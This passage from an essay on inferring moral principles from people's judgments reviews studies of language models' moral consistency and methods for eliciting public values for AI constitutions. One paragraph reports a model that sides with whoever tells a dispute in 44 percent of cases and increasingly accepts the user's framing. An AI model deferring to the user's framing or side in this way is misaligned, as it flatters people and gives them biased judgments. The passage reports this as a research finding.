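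Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting others after showing a model the cases where those principles had failed. This resembles the fourth step of the recipe for reflective equilibrium, except that the verdicts stay fixed. After these changes, the two ways of applying the principles agreed on 78 percent of choices, but the language model's accuracy rose by only one point.

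### Testing extracted principles on new cases

New choices are a fair test only if they differ from the old ones in ways that could change people's answers. Suppose a program sees only people's answers about presidents from their own party, and infers the principle that presidents should be free to make recess appointments. It will correctly predict 62 percent of further answers of the same kind, but only 21.5 percent of answers about the other party's presidents. Testing it on a random part of the original data would not reveal this drop, because all of that data is about presidents from people's own party.

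A researcher should therefore hold back one type of case, such as all the questions about one party's presidents, and test whether the principle still predicts the answers. Similarly, if raters only ever saw good long replies and bad short ones, a program couldn't determine whether they liked quality or length. Including some long, empty replies would help distinguish the two. When two constitutions fit the existing choices equally well, the most useful new cases are those where they lead to different verdicts. Applying each constitution in more than one way would also help, because a verdict that depends on the method doesn't come from the principles alone.

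### How consistent language models are

Language models both suggest and apply these principles, so their own moral consistency matters. Several 2026 studies tested it, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers changed between questions.

Models seem fairly steady when only minor details change. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models mostly kept their judgments after superficial changes to a story, but were highly sensitive to changes in its point of view. Extra reasoning also changed few verdicts in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared five model families' instant answers with their answers after long reasoning. Verdicts changed in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. In a different test, people who judged the same dilemmas a week apart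 switched sides 14 percent of the time.

In all five families, the ethical theory given as the basis for the verdict changed more often than the verdict itself. For GPT-5.5, the theory changed in 11 percent of scenarios. This looks like the human habit of keeping a verdict and finding a new reason for it. But the theory had more possible values than the verdict, which had only two, so it could change more often by chance alone.

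*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports much higher rates of contradiction, up to 78 percent of comparisons. The researchers asked models to reason within one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, then translated the answers into formal logic and checked them for contradictions. However, they tested three small models, far weaker than the leading ones, and each scenario provided only three comparisons. The questions within a scenario also raised slightly different moral issues, so some differences between answers may have been justified.

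Another study, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), tested whether models' choices fit any ranking of moral values at all. A ranking requires transitivity, so a model that puts care above loyalty and loyalty above authority must also put care above authority. The choices between A, B and C described earlier fail this test. Of the widely used models tested, only GPT-5.2 came close to passing, and it didn't pass on every set of stories. The paper argues that researchers should check whether a model's values form a ranking before asking whether they match people's. That seems right, since fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives each value a score whether or not the values form a ranking.

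Models, like people, can also state values that don't match their choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the size of this mismatch depends partly on which answers researchers allow. When models could answer that they had no preference between two values in the abstract, their remaining stated preferences matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much better. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many did so nearly every time, and the match disappeared. Showing models their own stated ranking didn't reliably make their choices match it.

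Training a model to be more consistent can leave other faults in place. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral questions by scoring its own arguments. After training, changing the order of the material affected its verdicts less. But when given the same dispute as told by each side, it still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent before training. It also accepted the user's framing of a question slightly more often, in 7.5 percent of cases, up from 5.2 percent. A developer who measured only the effect of order would have thought the model's moral judgment had improved.

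## Choosing how to ask people what they value

A model fitted to people's ratings can't reliably estimate how much honesty they would give up for kindness unless researchers ask them about that tradeoff. Researchers therefore have to solve some problems by choosing the right questions before they collect any answers. People can rate principles, judge cases, describe what they pay attention to, agree on rules as a group, or choose a rule before they know whom it will help. Each method assumes something different about how people hold principles, and gives misleading results when that assumption is wrong.

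### Rating principles

Asking people to rate principles is quick, and it works if they know their own principles and understand the words the same way. Research on moral foundations theory has relied heavily on this method. In the usual questionnaire, people rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments, such as whether someone was harmed or showed a lack of respect for authority. Liberals mostly stress care and fairness, while conservatives give similar weight to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (a concern with purity and degradation), so the two sides appear to have quite different moral outlooks.

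Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) argue in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* that the questionnaire overstates the difference. They wrote 74 short stories about wrongdoing, covering all five foundations, showed pairs of them to 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons, and asked which act was worse. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. The researchers then gave a new sample of 2,321 Americans pairs of statements from the questionnaire. The table shows how closely the American groups' rankings matched, where 1 is a perfect match.

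| Groups compared | Stories about wrongdoing | Questionnaire statements |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strong liberals and strong conservatives | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The questionnaire figures are imprecise because there were only 30 statements, but the gap is too large to be chance. Liberals gave sanctity little weight in the abstract, yet they condemned degrading acts in the stories about as much as conservatives did. Loyalty was an exception, dividing liberals from conservatives about as much in the stories as in the questionnaire. Even so, conservatives considered disloyalty less serious than cruelty or unfairness.

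Abstract wording could make people seem to disagree when they don't, in two ways. When a question mentions disrespect for authority, one person may imagine a child being rude to a parent and another a soldier refusing an order. People may also choose the principles that best support their politics, which would be another case of principle extraction.

The comparison somewhat favours the stories, though. They differed much more in seriousness than the statements did in importance, and it's easier for two groups to agree on a ranking when the items are far apart. The stories also left out political issues, because a person's view of abortion, say, might come from their party. The study therefore shows that a researcher who relied on the questionnaire would predict disagreements about everyday wrongdoing that mostly don't exist, but not that liberals and conservatives would agree about abortion.

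### Judging cases

People can judge cases without being able to state a principle. The researcher then has to infer the principle from their judgments, and will miss the effect of any feature that is the same in every case.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models' choices between kidney patients with people's choices in earlier studies. In one of those studies, 289 people each made 28 choices, one for every pair of eight patients. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). People generally gave age priority over drinking, but they could still prefer an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. A survey that asked people to rank age, drinking and health would show the general priority but not this exception.

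The number of comparisons this method requires grows quickly with the number of features. Three features with two values each make eight patients and 28 pairs, but five make 32 patients and 496 pairs. At ten seconds a choice, comparing all 496 would take well over an hour. Researchers usually ask about only some of the pairs and use a statistical model to estimate the rest, so the results again depend on the model's assumptions.

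Forcing people to choose also hides that some can't decide. In another study that Dickerson and colleagues used, people could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, and they did so in most kinds of case. The AI models, which are now old, rarely flipped. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 of the human answers. These models learned to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. It seems hard to work out afterwards where people were undecided, so it is better to let them say so.

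Letting them say why would be better still. Dickerson and colleagues gave the models other options in place of the coin flip, including that both patients deserved the kidney, that they were too similar, or that more information was needed. A person who finds two patients too similar may not mind which of them gets the kidney, while someone who thinks both deserve it may mind a great deal.

### Asking what people pay attention to

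A principle such as "be honest" is often too vague to settle a case, and a verdict on a case doesn't reveal the reason behind it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) therefore asked people what they pay attention to when making a choice that matters to them. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value in their sense, because the person cares about it for its own sake.

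Five hundred Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, tried the method. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what mattered in answering it. If someone offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about times they had lived by that value, or about a person they admired for it. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card, and the method worked even for people who began with a slogan like "Abortion is murder".

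To compare the cards, the researchers used GPT-4 to write stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and asked participants whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the formula Google first used for web pages, which gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Women who had considered an abortion produced the card "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other. As more people took part, this card rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts first, though the evidence is only one card on one topic.

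Most participants liked the process, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. But the method avoids a lot of conflict because of what it records. Two people who disagree about whether abortion should be legal may both want the girl to talk to someone wiser. Their cards would show this agreement and leave out the dispute over the law. The interviewer treats "Abortion is murder" as a slogan and looks for the value behind it, but many people sincerely mean it as a moral judgment.

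The stories are another weakness. The researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by showing other participants a story about the opposite change. If most of them also thought the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect how the stories were told rather than the values.

The method also assumes that people know what they pay attention to. Most of Cushman's participants couldn't name the distinction between intended harm and side effects that guided their ratings, so it would probably never have appeared on a card.

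The median participant took 15 minutes, which is short for an interview about values. The researchers estimate that about 4 percent of the time, a conflict had no solution that both sides would accept. They left these conflicts out of the graph.

### Asking groups to agree on rules

AI companies have also asked the public what rules their chatbots should follow. In a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 1,002 American adults proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a constitution. They removed duplicates and unusable proposals, which left 275 statements, and used software to sort the voters into two groups with similar opinions. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplied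 the two shares to get a score. They kept the statements that scored above about 0.72.

Suppose 95 percent of a group of 700 people agree with a rule, and 60 percent of a group of 300 do. Nearly 85 percent of all voters agree, but the rule fails because its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The smaller group can block a rule that most people support, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. A minority spread across both groups does not have the same protection.

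About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version in all nine categories tested, and performed about equally well on language and mathematics.

Looking for widely accepted rules tends to produce vague ones, because people agree on those most easily, as Prothro and Grigg's voters did. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize the public's constitution for including the rule "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". The participants in Anthropic's project never had to apply their rules, and Huang and colleagues left it to the model to resolve conflicts between them. For example, the constitution includes rules to choose the friendliest response and the most objective one,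 but the public hasn't said which should take priority when a user asks whether his dull novel is any good.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that started from cases instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. To find out whether these rankings fitted its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used people's rankings and explanations to draft changes to the Spec, some of which it adopted.

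The 80 percent may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. OpenAI concedes that the reasoning model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so that training could partly explain why it agreed with people. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, which would have been a useful check because the company was extracting principles from their verdicts. Participants judged each response without having to weigh one principle against another.

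Neither project had people work through their disagreements together. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator developed at Google DeepMind, was built to help people do this. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked people in small groups to write down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted a statement for the group and revised it after members criticised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and group members' views often moved closer together. Deliberation can correct misunderstandings that a survey would record as values. But it also changes people's opinions while measuring them, and people may accept a shared statement because it leaves out whatever they still disagree about. Researchers should therefore record each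 person's view privately before and after the discussion.

More recent exercises have been larger or more ambitious, but they don't solve these problems. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work (*Public Benefit Report*, 2026). But Claude's users are not a representative sample of the public, and a wish for free time doesn't settle how a chatbot should handle a moral conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in public feedback of this kind. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity, be independent of AI companies and governments, and help slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI was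 still designing its community assemblies in September 2026.

### Choosing a rule before knowing whom it helps

Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Researchers can apply this idea by having people choose a rule before they find out whom it favours. This can work even if people don't already hold a principle, as long as they can judge a rule fairly when they don't know whether it benefits them.

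Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments with 2,508 people, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Participants belonged to a group in which some members were worse off than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off members first. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Later, when they knew their position and could gain by changing their minds, they were more likely to keep to the principle they had chosen. This result is promising for researchers looking for principles that people will keep when the beneficiaries change, although a principle for sharing gains in a game is easier to keep than one that helps an opposing party.

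A veil is harder to create in politics because voters already know who is in power. Posner and Sunstein suggest delaying a rule's effect until a date so far off that nobody can predict who will be in power then. A survey could do the same by asking whether presidents should be free to make recess appointments from January 2037, after three more presidential elections. Loyalty to a particular president would affect the answers less than it did in the Bush and Obama surveys, so the answers would show more clearly what people think of the power itself.

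Posner and Sunstein also object that a veil hides information people need. Whether states should manage epidemics depends on how well their health departments work, and nobody knows how well they will work in 2037. In a survey, the researcher can describe today's conditions in full and leave out only the parties. But this works badly for issues such as abortion, because people can guess which party is on which side.

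People's attitudes to risk can also affect their choices behind a veil. Suppose a voter cares only about how many people live under her party's abortion policy. Her party has an even chance of controlling the federal government, and it runs states that contain half the population. If the federal government decides, her party's policy will apply to everyone or nobody, whereas if the states decide, it will certainly apply to half the population. The average is the same, so her choice depends only on her attitude to risk. If she dislikes risk, she will choose the states, and a researcher who doesn't ask why may conclude that she believes in states' rights. Weidinger and colleagues found that attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain their participants' choices, but that may not hold for a question like this one.

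### A protocol for "should states or Washington decide?"

A researcher can combine several of these methods so that each checks for errors the others miss. The protocol in the table uses two main sessions four weeks apart and a short third one. It includes twelve disputes between a state and the federal government, each with a description of which party controls which government. In one, a state limits how much river water farms may use during a drought, and the federal government wants to cancel the limit. The times are rough estimates.

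| Step | Cost | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the principle, any exceptions, and whether party should matter | Three minutes, plus the work of reading written answers | Exceptions that people invent after hearing a case |
| Ask for verdicts on the disputes, allowing "I can't decide" | Four minutes | Principles that people state but don't apply |
| Swap the parties, giving each version to a random half | No extra time, but about 390 people per version in each party to detect a ten-point gap reliably | Party loyalty that looks like a principle |
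| Repeat the disputes after four weeks, six unchanged and six with the parties swapped | A second payment, and the loss of people who don't return | Slips and passing moods that look like changes of mind |
| Show people any conflicts in their answers | Five minutes, and some risk of pressuring them | Apparent conflicts that come from a difference the researcher overlooked |
| Record whether they revise the principle or the verdict, and ask again later | A short third session | Wrong guesses about which of the two they care about more, and revisions that don't last |
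| Keep unresolved conflicts in the data | Results that give no single answer to some questions | Settled values attributed to people who have none |

People who state a principle first may adjust their verdicts to fit it, so a random half of respondents should give their verdicts first. Any difference between the halves would show how much the order of the questions influenced the answers.

Suppose Grace, a Democrat, says states should decide unless basic rights are at stake, and that it shouldn't matter which party is in charge. In the first session, the drought dispute is between a state run by Democrats and a federal government run by Republicans, and she sides with the state. Four weeks later she judges the same dispute with the parties swapped, and sides with the federal government. That one change could be a slip, but she changes her verdict in four of the six disputes where the parties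 were swapped, each time in the Democrats' favour, and in only one of the six that stayed the same.

Six unchanged disputes are too few to measure how often Grace changes a verdict by mistake, so the researcher uses the rate for the whole sample. If people change 15 percent of their verdicts on unchanged disputes, someone who ignores party has about a 0.6 percent chance of changing at least four of their six verdicts on the swapped disputes. Party loyalty is therefore the more likely explanation for Grace's changes. But in a sample of 1,000 people who all ignored party, about six would change that many by chance.

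The researcher shows Grace her principle and her two verdicts on the drought, and asks whether she wants to change anything. Keeping everything the same should be as easy as choosing any other answer, since Royzman's students had felt pressured to give up their reasons. The researcher should also show some participants two verdicts that don't conflict. If many of them revise those too, people are probably changing their answers to please the researcher.

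Grace might say she should have sided with the state both times, which keeps her principle and corrects a verdict. Or she might say that the federal government should manage rivers that cross state borders. The researcher can test this new exception on a dispute she hasn't seen, such as one about smoke drifting into the next state, with the parties' positions set so that the exception works against the Democrats. Or she might say that she trusts Democrats more with water. In that case she has to give up her claim that party shouldn't matter, and the researcher has learned about a preference that was missing from her original principle.

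She may also see the conflict but be unable to resolve it. The researcher should then record that she generally favours the states but is undecided about water when Democrats control Washington. Averaging her two verdicts would make her look indifferent, when she feels pulled both ways. Anyone who later uses the data to draft a law or train a model can see that she hasn't settled this question, and can ask her again or put it to a vote.

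A researcher who can run only one session can still ask for the principle, collect verdicts and randomise the parties. That would show whether party affects the group's answers, but not which members are like Grace.
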